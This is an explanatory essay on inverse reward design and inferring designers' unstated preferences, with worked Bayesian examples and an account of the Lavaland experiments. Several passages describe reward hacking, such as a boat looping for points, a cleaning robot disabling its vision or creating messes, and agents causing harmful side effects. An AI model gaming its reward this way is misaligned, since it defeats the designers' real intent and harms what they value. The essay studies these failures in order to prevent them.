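# Inferring unstated preferences from designers' reward choices and the state of the environment

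## What a reward function leaves unsaid

AI agents are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, and the agent searches for the behaviour that earns the highest total. The weak point is the reward function, because the designer writes down the task and leaves out many other things she cares about, most of them so familiar that they never come to mind. Since about 2017, researchers have tried to infer these unstated preferences from evidence that people produce anyway. One method, inverse reward design, uses the written reward as evidence of what its designer meant. Another uses the way people have already arranged a home or workplace as evidence of how they want it kept.

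*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) uses a household robot as its standard example. Alice asks the robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention the vase on the shortest path. The robot's reward counts only being at the door, so it takes the shortest path and breaks the vase. *Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019), written for general readers, explains that the robot can predict perfectly well that the vase will break. The robot breaks it anyway because its reward includes no penalty for doing so.

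### States, features and weights

A state is a full description of the environment at one moment, including where the robot is and whether the vase is whole. An action is something the robot can do in a state, such as step left. The dynamics are the rules for how actions and natural processes turn one state into the next. Here, one rule is that the robot breaks the vase if it rolls over the vase's square. A feature is a measured property of a state or a whole path, such as the number of broken vases. A linear reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results.

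Suppose the robot has ten time steps. The direct path takes four of them and leaves six at the door, while the detour takes six and leaves four. Alice's written reward gives a weight of 1 to each time step at the door. It does not mention vases, so breaking one has a weight of 0. The direct path scores 6 and the detour 4. If Alice actually gives a weight of −10 to a broken vase, then the direct path is worth −4 to her and the detour is still worth 4.

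An agent that optimises a reward is indifferent to whatever the reward omits, because omitted features have zero weight. It would have broken the vase to save a single time step, even if the vase had been worth a thousand times more. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, concluded more generally that an agent in a large environment may cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

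The true reward scores outcomes as the designer would actually want them scored, and nobody ever writes it down in full. The proxy reward is the function she writes and gives to the agent. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, point out that she writes it with certain situations in mind, the training environment. After deployment, the agent meets a test environment, which may contain things she never considered, such as lava in the path of a robot built for grass and dirt. A proxy doesn't have to be written by hand. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies the same terms to rewards that developers fit to people's choices between alternatives, as they commonly do in reinforcement learning from human feedback.

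A penalty for breaking the vase would not cover other damage the robot could do in the room, such as shorting out a socket or damaging the walls, as Amodei and colleagues observe. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes spelling out every such constraint as labour-intensive and brittle. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws a parallel with the law and economics of contracts, which parties leave incomplete because a complete contract would be impossible or too expensive to write. The paper argues that perfect reward specification is likewise routinely unattainable. On this view, gaps in the reward are normal, and better specification will reduce them but not eliminate them.

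### Side effects and reward hacking

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its reward does not include. It can be bad, neutral or welcome. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* describes a delivery robot that should not spill coffee on the carpet or run over cats, but that may be unable to avoid running over ants outdoors. The difference between cats and ants here comes from people's preferences, not from the environment's dynamics. But Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because they tend to disrupt a status quo that may already reflect what people prefer.

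Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while scoring badly on the true reward. Amodei and colleagues imagine an office-cleaning robot whose reward falls with every mess it sees. The robot could avoid the penalty by disabling its own vision. If the reward instead counts messes cleaned, the robot could make new messes to clean up.

Shah and Krasheninnikov's robot waiter shows both failures under one rule. It earns one point for each dish it serves, with an incentive to hurry. It may track dirt over the furniture and knock over a cabinet of wine bottles, which are side effects because the rule doesn't cover furniture or wine. It may also split one dish into several smaller ones or serve empty plates, which exploits the rule's own measure, the number of dishes served. The distinction is not sharp, because the robot that breaks Alice's vase also scores well by the proxy and badly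 by the true reward. Marklund and colleagues also use "reward hacking" broadly, for undesirable outcomes of misspecified objectives in general.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled a world of limited resources in which a person values L attributes but the reward includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. They derived necessary and sufficient conditions under which an agent that keeps optimising drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. When resources are scarce, the agent can improve the listed attributes by diverting resources from the unlisted ones, so an omitted attribute may end up far worse than if the agent had left it alone.

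Marklund and colleagues concede that most known cases of reward hacking have been benign and that designers can typically repair the objective, but they argue that this depends on the agents' limited capability. Under their conditions, an agent acting at random does little harm, whereas a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective over outcomes causes a catastrophe, and the designer would have to supply a prohibitive amount of information to prevent it. These are theorems about idealised models, and they depend heavily on the objective being fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person who can update the proxy over time can reach better results.

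### The frame problem and its counterpart

Logic has a similar, older problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969 and AI researchers call the frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* illustrates it with two rules, that painting an object gives it a new colour and that moving an object gives it a new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is blue and in the garden. The two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because they do not rule out that moving an object changes its colour. One remedy is to add a "frame axiom" for each property that an action leaves unchanged, but with M actions and N properties that takes almost M × N axioms. Logicians eventually found compact ways to state a default instead, the common sense law of inertia, by which an action leaves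 a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. According to the encyclopedia, the technical problem is now more or less solved, but philosophers still dispute how a reasoner could pick out what is relevant to an action without going through everything it knows.

A reward function specifies what a task should change and omits the much longer list of what it should not. These omitted items are called frame conditions, or "frame properties" by Shah and colleagues. Software engineers faced the same problem. In *"And nothing else"*, Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter traced the length and clumsiness of formal program specifications to the lack of a way to say that a procedure "changes nothing else".

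The logicians' solution does not work for the robot, though. The law of inertia is a default about facts, which Alice's robot already has right, but the robot needs a default about value. Alice cannot supply one just by adding "and change nothing else", because the room changes by itself, many changes don't matter to her, and she would welcome some. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest that designers forget frame conditions because people have very many of these preferences and are used to having them satisfied.

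### Reading choices as evidence

To infer preferences from what people do, an agent needs a model of how preferences lead to choices. A model of perfect choosers is too rigid, since one clumsy step by Alice would rule out the correct account of what she wants. Researchers therefore usually assume that people are noisily rational, meaning that they choose better options exponentially more often than worse ones:

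P(choice) ∝ exp(beta × value)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all the options gives a probability. The parameter beta sets how reliable the person is. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that choice is completely random when beta is zero, and that the person becomes certain to choose the best option as beta grows towards infinity.

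Suppose Alice crosses the room herself, and the detour is worth 4 to her and the direct path −4. She takes the detour with probability 0.98 at a beta of 0.5, but only 0.69 at a beta of 0.1.

With Bayes' rule, the agent can reason in the other direction, from choices to preferences. It starts with a prior, the probability it gives each candidate reward before seeing any evidence. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the evidence if that candidate were correct, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Suppose there are two candidates, each with a prior of 0.5. In one, Alice assigns −10 to a broken vase, and in the other she assigns it 0. With beta at 0.5, she would take the detour with probability 0.98 if she cared about the vase and 0.27 if she did not. After she takes it once, the posterior probability that she cares is 0.79, and a second detour raises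 it to 0.93. Had the agent assumed a beta of 0.1, the first detour would have raised it only to 0.61. How much the agent learns from each act therefore depends on how reliable it assumes the person is, and an agent that sets this reliability too high will become overconfident.

This small calculation is an instance of inverse reinforcement learning, the inference of a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for optimal behaviour and characterised the set of all rewards that would make a given behaviour optimal. That set always has more than one member, because a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal. Later versions assume a noisily rational demonstrator and look for the feature weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Even then, some things are not identifiable, meaning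 that even unlimited data of the available kind could not determine them. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) gives a simple case, using the technical name for noisily rational choice. Doubling every value and halving beta leaves every choice probability the same, so choices reveal only the product of beta and the scale of the reward.

An agent can learn what people want from more than demonstrations. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) showed that one formula covers a wide range of human acts once the agent knows which options the person was choosing among and what robot behaviour each option corresponds to. For example, a person who switches a robot off could have let it carry on, a designer who writes one proxy reward could have written another, and people who leave a room in a certain state could have left it in a different one. The drawback is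 that the options are often unspoken, and an agent that guesses the wrong set will draw the wrong conclusion.

One known fault of the formula as a model of people is that it implies the odds between two options never depend on what else is available. *LESS is More* (2020) applies an old objection, the duplicates problem, to robot and human paths. If two equally good detours pass left and right of the vase, the formula gives each a probability of one half. Add a second left-hand path that differs by a centimetre, and the probability of going left rises to two thirds, although nobody's preferences have changed. Almost every path through a room has near-copies, so the objection is especially serious in this setting. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* defends the formula as the only consistent choice where its axioms suit the domain, but duplicates violate one of those axioms. Researchers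 still use the formula with additions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), for example, combines it with a model of a person whose own estimate of what is rewarding improves over time.

### Where the missing constraints could come from

Researchers have proposed four sources from which an agent could infer constraints that nobody wrote down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the proxy reward itself, which they argue the agent should interpret in context, as evidence about the situations its designer had in mind. Shah and colleagues use the state of the world. For example, an intact vase in a room where someone has been living suggests that the person took care not to break it.

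The agent could also ask the designer questions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention asking for help as one way an agent could use its uncertainty, and Shah and Krasheninnikov say that the robot would ideally consult Alice when the written reward conflicts with the inferred one.

The remaining proposal is a general limit on change, called an impact penalty, which penalizes altering the environment or losing options in it without inferring what people value. Such a penalty could protect the vase even if Alice had left no trace of caring about it, but it would also penalize changes that she wants.

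## The view that a written reward speaks only for the situations its designer considered

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced inverse reward design with a story about lava. Alice, an AI engineer, wants a robot to travel to a target outdoors. She expects it to meet lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and avoiding grass where possible. When the deployed robot comes to lava, its perception system has no category for it and returns a meaningless classification. The reward function turns this into an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight in. In an abstract released before the conference, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues gave the more ordinary example of a reward that works on clean roads but leads to driving too fast on snowy ones.

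In Alice's tests, a reward that ignored lava and a reward that penalised it would have produced the same behaviour, because there was no lava. The robot therefore can't infer anything about lava from her choice between them. This is what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mean by interpreting a reward in context.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that the robot needs the right kind of uncertainty about its reward, and that the training environment determines what that is. Here the robot should be fairly confident about grass, which Alice's tests covered, and unsure about lava. A robot that doubted every weight equally would also doubt that Alice wants it to keep off the grass.

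### From limited agents to limited designers

The formal starting point for this view is *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009), which aimed to explain why animals find some things rewarding that do not directly help them reproduce. The paper distinguishes a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole history, from a reward function, which drives its learning along the way. Reinforcement learning usually treats the two as one. The optimal reward function is the one that leads the agent to the highest expected fitness across a range of environments, and it need not resemble the fitness function.

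An experiment by Singh and colleagues shows how the best reward can differ from the measure of fitness. A simulated agent lives in a grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every time step in which it is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. They tried 3,240 reward functions, and every one that beat the best reward based on hunger alone also penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agent did not eat often enough.

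Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) turned this into advice for engineers in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. They argued that because agents are often limited, designers should often give them goals that differ from the designers' own. In one test, a simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors and could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. The designer cared only about worms eaten. When the worm was too far away for the bird to foresee eating it, a reward for worms alone did not help the bird choose where to go. An extra reward for actions it had not taken recently made it search systematically and eat more worms. The extra reward made no difference to a bird that could plan eight or more steps ahead, which was far enough to reach any worm. Sorg and colleagues conjectured that an agent without limits would never need a reward different from the designer's goal.

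Hadfield-Menell and colleagues kept the structure of this problem but treated the designer, rather than the agent, as limited. In the earlier work, the designer deliberately writes a reward that differs from her goal to compensate for a weak agent. In inverse reward design, the agent may be perfectly capable, and the reward differs from the designer's goal because she makes mistakes. The agent must infer the reward she would have wanted from the one she wrote.

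### The formal problem

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the term "world model" for an environment with no reward attached, consisting of its states, actions, dynamics and a time limit. A reward design problem, which they take from Singh and colleagues, then has four parts:

- the true reward
- a world model of the training environment
- the set of proxy rewards the designer could write
- an agent model, which gives the probability of each path the agent might take under a given proxy

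The designer's job is to choose a proxy reward that leads the agent to behave well according to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that she knows the true reward only implicitly. She can recognise good behaviour in her tests without being able to write down the function that defines it.

In the inverse problem, the robot knows the training environment, the set of possible proxies, the agent model and the proxy that Alice wrote, but not the true reward. It starts with a prior over a set of candidate true rewards and uses Alice's proxy to compute a posterior. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use linear rewards, so each candidate is a list of weights. *Active Inverse Reward Design* points out that the candidates could take any form, provided the robot has a prior over them and can approximate the posterior.

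But the candidates have to include one close to the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that describes terrain by the red, green and blue values of its colour. Its candidate rewards would be weighted sums of those three numbers, and none is likely to match what Alice wants from grass, dirt and lava.

To connect the proxy to the true reward, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make an assumption about how people write rewards. The better the behaviour that a proxy produces in the training environment, judged by the true reward, the more likely the designer is to write it. This is the noisily rational formula again, now applied to a choice between proxies:

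P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(beta × expected true value)

Here w stands for the true weights. To find the expected true value, the robot works out which paths an agent would take in the training environment if it followed the proxy, then scores those paths with w. With a linear reward, this is the same as averaging the paths' features and multiplying the averages by w. Beta measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. The model treats the agent as noisily rational too, so both Alice's choice of proxy and the agent's choice of path can be imperfect.

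The proxy enters this formula only through the behaviour it produces in training, so its weights don't need to resemble the true weights. In principle, the formula could also handle the thirst penalty that Singh and colleagues found, as long as the agent model included the agent's limits. Such a penalty produces behaviour that serves the designer's goal, even though it isn't part of that goal.

Marklund and colleagues also treat the true reward as a random variable that the agent cannot observe. But they assume that once the true reward is fixed, the proxy does not depend on the environment. Inverse reward design needs the proxy to depend on both the true reward and the training environment, because otherwise the robot could not work out which parts of the proxy Alice's tests had covered.

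### A worked example with grass and lava

Suppose Alice's training map has two routes to the target. The shortcut takes 4 steps and crosses 2 cells of grass, while the detour takes 6 steps and crosses none. The map has no lava.

The robot knows that Alice's penalty for each step is 1. It does not know whether her penalty for a cell of grass is 0.5 or 3, or whether her weight for a cell of lava is −10 or +10. It starts by giving each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. The robot considers +10 possible because it has no prior knowledge of lava, which could be something Alice would love it to find.

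To keep the numbers simple, suppose beta is 1 and Alice can write only two proxies, one that sends the robot along the shortcut and one that sends it along the detour. She writes the detour proxy.

If the grass penalty is 0.5, the shortcut is worth −4 − (2 × 0.5) = −5 to Alice and the detour is worth −6. She slightly prefers the shortcut, so the probability that she writes the detour proxy is exp(−6) / (exp(−6) + exp(−5)), or 0.27. If the penalty is 3, the shortcut is worth −4 − (2 × 3) = −10, and the probability that she writes the detour proxy rises to 0.98.

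| Grass penalty | Lava weight | Value of shortcut | Value of detour | Probability of the detour proxy | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −10 | −5 | −6 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | +10 | −5 | −6 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | −6 | 0.98 | 0.39 |
| 3 | +10 | −10 | −6 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

The probability of the high grass penalty rises from 0.50 to about 0.79. The probabilities for the lava weight stay at 50/50 because neither route crosses lava, so the robot multiplies that weight by zero in every row.

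The robot's conclusion about grass depends on beta, which reflects how skilled a designer it takes Alice to be. With beta at 0.1, it treats her as a poor designer and raises the probability of the high grass penalty only to 0.56, while with beta at 2 it raises it to 0.89. The lava weight stays at 50/50 for any beta.

The robot has learned only that Alice's reward contains no information about lava, so it considers lava equally likely to be very good or very bad. To avoid lava, it needs some other reason, such as a prior belief that unfamiliar terrain is dangerous or a cautious way of planning.

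The robot would draw a different conclusion from the same proxy if Alice had considered lava. Suppose her map had instead contained a 4-step route across one cell of lava and a 6-step route across ordinary dirt, and she had written a reward that sent the robot over the lava. If her true reward for lava were −10, the lava route would be worth −14 and the dirt route −6, so she would almost never have written that reward. The robot would put the probability that lava is bad at about 0.0003. Her omission of a lava penalty is strong evidence here because she saw its effects and accepted them. It would be no evidence if it had no effects for her to see.

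The method therefore depends on an accurate record of what Alice considered. If the robot's record of the training environment included lava in a corner of the map that she never looked at, the robot could mistake her oversight for a deliberate choice.

This view also has an odd consequence for designers who think ahead. Suppose Alice gives lava a weight of −10 in her proxy as a precaution, although there is no lava in training. The robot will still consider the two lava weights equally likely. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this explicitly, writing that two rewards that produce similar behaviour in training should count as equally likely "regardless of which one the designer actually specified". A person who read Alice's code would surely conclude that she had thought about lava and didn't want the robot in it. In this model, the robot could reach that conclusion only if its training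 environment included lava.

### Features that always occur together

The same reasoning applies to reward hacking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a boat-racing game in which an agent looped in place to collect points and never finished the race. Suppose that in every situation the designer considered, a boat's points were proportional to how well it raced. A reward for points and a reward for racing well would have produced the same behaviour in those situations, so her choice of points would be no evidence that she cared about points for their own sake.

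More generally, if two features always take the same value in training, the robot can learn only the sum of their weights. Any true reward with that sum explains the proxy equally well, even if it puts all the weight on one feature. After deployment, the two features may take different values. A robot that takes the proxy literally will then pursue whichever feature the designer happened to write down, while one that has done the inference can account for the fact that her choice between them was arbitrary.

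### Why the likelihood is hard to compute

Most of the technical difficulty is in turning the formula for P(proxy | w) into an actual probability. The robot has to divide by a normalising constant, which here is a total over all the proxies that Alice could have written:

Z(w) = sum over proxies of exp(beta × expected true value of the behaviour each produces)

When the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many proxies and the sum becomes an integral.

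The robot would learn nothing about grass without dividing by Z(w). In the worked example, the detour is worth −6 whichever candidate is correct, since it crosses neither grass nor lava. Before normalising, all four candidates therefore receive the same score, exp(−6), or about 0.0025. But Z(w) differs with the grass penalty. It is about 0.0092 when the penalty is 0.5 and about 0.0025 when it is 3. Dividing by Z(w) compares the proxy Alice wrote with those she passed over. The detour proxy supports a high grass penalty only because she could have chosen a shortcut proxy and did not.

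Dividing by Z(w) also cancels anything that all the options share. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that adding the same amount to a feature on every path in training leaves the posterior unchanged. The robot can therefore learn about the lava weight only if Alice's routes differ in how much lava they cross. If both routes had crossed one unavoidable cell of lava, the lava weight would have added the same amount to the value of each, and the robot would still have learned nothing about it.

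Z(w) is hard to compute because there may be infinitely many proxies, and to evaluate each one the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out how an agent would behave under it. Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable, because it has its own normalising constant in addition to the one that makes the posterior sum to one. Common sampling methods avoid computing the posterior's constant by comparing two candidates at a time, so that it cancels, but Z(w) remains because it differs between candidates.

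The two constants are easy to confuse. The integral runs over proxies because Alice chose among proxies. One conference reviewer of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' paper thought it should run over true rewards, and feared "substantial confusion" at the paper's core. The reviewer revised the score after the authors' explanation.

### Two approximations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two ways to approximate Z(w). One is to sample a limited number of proxies, work out how an agent would behave under each, and add up the results. The robot can reuse this planning for every candidate set of true weights, because the behaviour a proxy produces doesn't depend on them.

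They found in practice that it helped to add the candidate w itself to the sample of proxies. A plausible reason is that if Alice could write her true reward w directly, the resulting behaviour would usually be about as good as she could get, so w would contribute one of the largest terms to the total. A random sample may easily miss w, which would make the total too small and the candidate look more probable than it should.

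The approximate constant is therefore

Z(w) ≈ exp(beta × w·φ_w) + sum over i of exp(beta × w·φ_i)

where φ_i is the list of features that results from optimising sampled proxy i, φ_w is the list that results from optimising w, and the dot stands for the weighted sum.

Copies of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues differ in the term for w. One preprint prints it as w·φ_w, without the exponential. The version in the conference proceedings has exp(w·φ_w), which still lacks beta. A corrected preprint has exp(beta × w·φ_w), which matches the exact formula. The version without the exponential must be a misprint, because in the worked example, with a grass penalty of 0.5, the best route is worth −5, which would make both the total and the probability negative.

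The other approximation replaces the proxies with paths. Instead of comparing the behaviour Alice obtained with the behaviour that other proxies would have produced, the robot compares it with every path through the training environment:

Z(w) ≈ (sum over paths of exp(w·φ(path)))^beta

The approximation equals the probability of beta independent demonstrations whose features average φ, under the standard noisily rational version of inverse reinforcement learning. In that model, the probability of a single demonstrated path is exp(w·φ(path)) divided by the sum of the same quantity over all paths. Multiplying the probabilities of the beta demonstrations gives exp(beta × w·φ) divided by that sum raised to the power beta.

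In effect, the robot optimises Alice's proxy reward in the training environment, records the features of the resulting behaviour, and runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as if Alice had demonstrated that behaviour beta times. Beta increases with Alice's assumed skill at writing rewards.

In the worked example, both approaches give the high grass penalty a probability of 0.79 when beta is 1, because there is one proxy for each route, so comparing proxies is the same as comparing routes. When beta is 2, the exact calculation gives 0.89 and the imagined demonstrations give 0.93. The lava weight stays at 50/50 in both approaches.

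The approximation reduces a written reward to a set of demonstrations. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not regard this as a loss, because in their view a proxy specifies only which behaviour is good in the training environment. The practical difference from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is that the robot generates the demonstrations from a reward Alice writes, so she doesn't have to demonstrate anything.

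### The analogy with conversation

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people understand each other in conversation. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's 1975 work on pragmatics, the study of what speakers convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. If someone says that some of the apples are red, listeners usually conclude that not all of them are. The sentence would also be true if every apple were red, but a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so.

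Bayesian models of language reproduce this inference in stages. The first stage is an imaginary literal listener, who takes each sentence at face value. The second is a speaker, who chooses her sentence based on how the literal listener would interpret it. The third is a pragmatic listener, who infers what this speaker most likely meant.

Suppose that either all the apples are red or only some are, and that the two possibilities are equally likely at the start. A literal listener who hears "some" gives each a probability of one half, and one who hears "all" is certain that all are red. Suppose also that the speaker chooses among true sentences in proportion to the probability the literal listener would then give to what she means. If all the apples are red, "all" scores 1 and "some" scores one half, so she says "some" only a third of the time. If only some are red, she always says "some".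 A pragmatic listener who hears "some" therefore gives a probability of three quarters to only some being red.

In inverse reward design, the literal listener is the agent that optimises the proxy as written. Alice is the speaker, who picks a proxy by considering what such an agent would do with it. The pragmatic listener is the robot that infers her true reward. Its conclusion about the grass follows the same reasoning as the one about the apples. Alice could have written the reward that led to the shortcut, and her decision not to suggests that she minds the grass.

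Lava is different because a listener can infer something from what a speaker left unsaid only if saying it would have mattered. Saying "all" would have changed what the literal listener believed about the apples, but a lava penalty would have changed nothing in an environment without lava, so its absence is uninformative. A pragmatic reading of a reward can still strengthen what the designer wrote in other cases, as it does for grass.

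The analogy is weaker in one respect, because Alice, in this model, writes for an agent that will take her literally, whereas a speaker usually shares a context with her listener and adapts to how the listener will understand her. If Alice knew that the robot would interpret her reward, she might write a different one, and the robot's model of her would then be wrong.

### Rewards for several environments

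In the original method, Alice writes one proxy for everything she has in mind. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate proxy for each of several training environments. She then doesn't have to find a single set of weights that works in all of them at once. The robot assumes that she wrote each proxy with only the true reward and that particular environment in mind, which allows it to multiply the likelihoods:

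P(w | all proxies) ∝ P(w) × P(proxy 1 | w, environment 1) × P(proxy 2 | w, environment 2) × …

Because each proxy only has to work in its own environment, the weights in different proxies may contradict one another. The robot treats each proxy as evidence about what good behaviour looks like in that environment, so it does not have to decide which proxy is right.

If Alice gives the robot a second proxy, written for the map with the 4-step lava route and the 6-step dirt route, and this proxy sends the robot over the dirt, the probability that lava is bad rises from 0.50 to more than 0.9999. The estimate for grass stays at 0.79 because neither route on the second map crosses grass. One map is enough to settle whether lava is bad, but only if Alice thinks to include lava in it, which she did not do in the original story.

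## Acting cautiously on what the reward does not settle

In the grass and lava example, the robot finished its inference with two possible lava weights, −10 and +10, still equally likely. Suppose Alice now deploys it on a map with two routes to the target. One takes 3 steps and crosses one lava cell, while the other takes 6 steps over dirt. Each step still reduces the reward by 1.

| Route | Value if lava is −10 | Value if lava is +10 | Average | Worst case |
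|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 steps, one cell of lava | −13 | +7 | −3 | −13 |
| 6 steps, all dirt | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The route across the lava has an expected reward of −3 and a worst case of −13, while the route round it has −6 for both. A robot that maximises its expected reward therefore drives across the lava, and one that judges each route by its worst case goes round. Both robots have the same posterior, so the inference alone doesn't keep a robot out of the lava.

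### Why averaging discards the uncertainty

With a linear reward, the expected value of a path depends only on the average of the weights:

E[w·φ(path)] = E[w]·φ(path)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that maximizing expected reward is therefore the same as planning with the mean reward. The mean lava weight here is 0, the same as in a proxy that omits lava. So even after inference, the averaging robot treats lava exactly as if it had taken Alice's proxy literally. It would do the same if the two possible weights were −1,000 and +1,000.

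Inference can still change what an averaging robot does, but only by moving the mean, as it did for grass. The robot would also go round the lava if its prior made it fairly sure that unfamiliar terrain is harmful. If p is the probability that lava is bad, the lava route is worth 7 − 20p on average, which falls below the −6 for going round once p exceeds 0.65.

### One worst case for the path, or one for each step

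Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot draw a set of candidate rewards from its posterior and plan for the least favourable of them. They tried two versions. In one, the robot scores the whole path under each candidate and keeps the lowest score:

choose the path with the highest value of: min over w of w·φ(path)

In the other, it looks for the least favourable candidate again at every step:

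choose the path with the highest value of: sum over steps of (min over w of w·φ(state))

The whole-path and per-step versions can disagree when a map contains two unfamiliar terrains. Suppose the robot has drawn two candidate reward functions, one with lava at −10 and ice at +10, and one with the weights swapped. A 3-step path crosses one cell of each terrain. The lava and ice cancel out under either candidate, so the path scores −3 in the whole-path version, and the robot prefers it to the 6-step dirt route. The per-step version counts −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice, so the path scores −23 and the robot avoids it.

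The per-step version is more pessimistic because it can combine low rewards from different candidates. But it performed substantially better in a preliminary comparison by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who suspect this is because the sample of candidates was limited. The whole-path version works only if at least one sampled candidate assigns a low reward to every unfamiliar terrain. If there were five such terrains, and each independently had an equal chance of getting a high or low reward, only one candidate in 32 would qualify. The per-step version needs only one candidate that assigns a low reward to each terrain, and it can be a different candidate for each.

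The per-step minimum is also easier to plan with, because it gives every state a fixed score and ordinary planning methods apply. The whole-path minimum doesn't break down into scores for individual states, so the robot has to solve a different kind of optimisation problem.

### Why a cautious robot needs a reference point

Moving a feature's zero point shifts its value by the same amount on every path. A robot that averages over candidate rewards still ranks the paths the same way, because their expected values all shift equally. A robot that plans for the worst case may choose a different path, because the shift is worth different amounts under different candidate rewards.

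Suppose the robot in the lava example measures each route relative to the lava route. The lava route then scores 0 whatever the weights are. The dirt route scores +7 if lava is bad, since it avoids a loss, and −13 if lava is good, since it misses a gain. Its worst case, −13, is below 0, so the cautious robot drives across the lava, even though the map, the candidates and the rule haven't changed.

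The general problem, according to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that if one of two actions serves as the zero point, the robot will always choose it unless the other is better under every candidate reward. They argue that, because the zero of a feature is usually arbitrary, the designer has to choose a meaningful reference for the robot to compare each path with, and they tried three such references.

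The robot gives its initial state the same value under every candidate reward function, so when it is very unsure about everything else, it will try to stay there.

The robot compares each path with its training behaviour, meaning the average features it would have collected by following the proxy in the training environment. In the example, Alice's proxy led to a 6-step path with no grass or lava, worth −6 under every candidate reward. Relative to that path, the dirt route scores 0 and the lava route scores −7 at worst, so the robot takes the dirt route.

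**The other available paths.** For each candidate, the robot adds up exp(value) over all paths and takes the logarithm. The result is close to the value of the best path when one path is far better than the rest, so the robot is roughly measuring how far each path falls short of the best one. With only the two routes above, the lava route falls short by 7 if lava is bad, and the dirt route falls short by 13 if lava is good. The robot crosses the lava to avoid the larger shortfall.

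In the preliminary comparison, the training behaviour worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to their training and test maps being so similar that the robot could usually find a path much like one available in training. They expected the right choice to vary with the situation. A robot moved from a garden to a warehouse might find no such path.

*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents in small grid worlds against the worst reward within a set distance of the original. Worst-case returns improved when the training excluded changes to the reward's numbers that don't affect which behaviour is best.

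### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the whole method in 2017 in Lavaland, a grid world with four types of terrain: target, grass, dirt and lava. The true reward favours reaching the target quickly, staying off the grass and avoiding lava. Apart from the targets, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava.

They compared robots that used inverse reward design and worst-case planning with a robot that only optimised the proxy, measuring the share of runs in which each robot entered lava. They also compared the two approximations of the normalising constant, one based on sampled proxies and the other on imagined demonstrations.

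In two of the four conditions, the robot could perceive the terrain types directly:

- **Side effects.** The robot had one indicator for each terrain, including lava.
- **Reward hacking.** The robot had two sensors, each with indicators for grass, dirt and target. The sensors agreed in training. On the test maps, lava looked like grass to one sensor and like a target to the other.

The two sensors always agree in training, so training can't show which one the reward should rely on. Suppose one sensor reads lava as the target. A robot that takes its proxy reward literally, and whose proxy relies on that sensor, may head for the lava if it is closer than the real target. A cautious robot also considers rewards that rely on the other sensor, which reads the lava as grass, so it prefers a target that both sensors recognise.

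The remaining two conditions replaced the indicators with 50 measurements per cell, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the cell's terrain. The designer wanted to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In the raw-observation condition, the researchers fitted a linear formula to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains to predict these rewards from the measurements. In the classifier condition, they trained a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, and assigned each label its reward.

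Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published the results as a bar chart without exact figures. The robots that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than the literal robot in both conditions with indicators. The results with raw observations were essentially the same, which is more impressive because neither the designer nor the robot had any concept of lava. Many ways of weighting 50 measurements give similar rewards for grass, dirt and target but different rewards for a cell that looks like none of them, and this uncertainty led the robot to avoid such cells.

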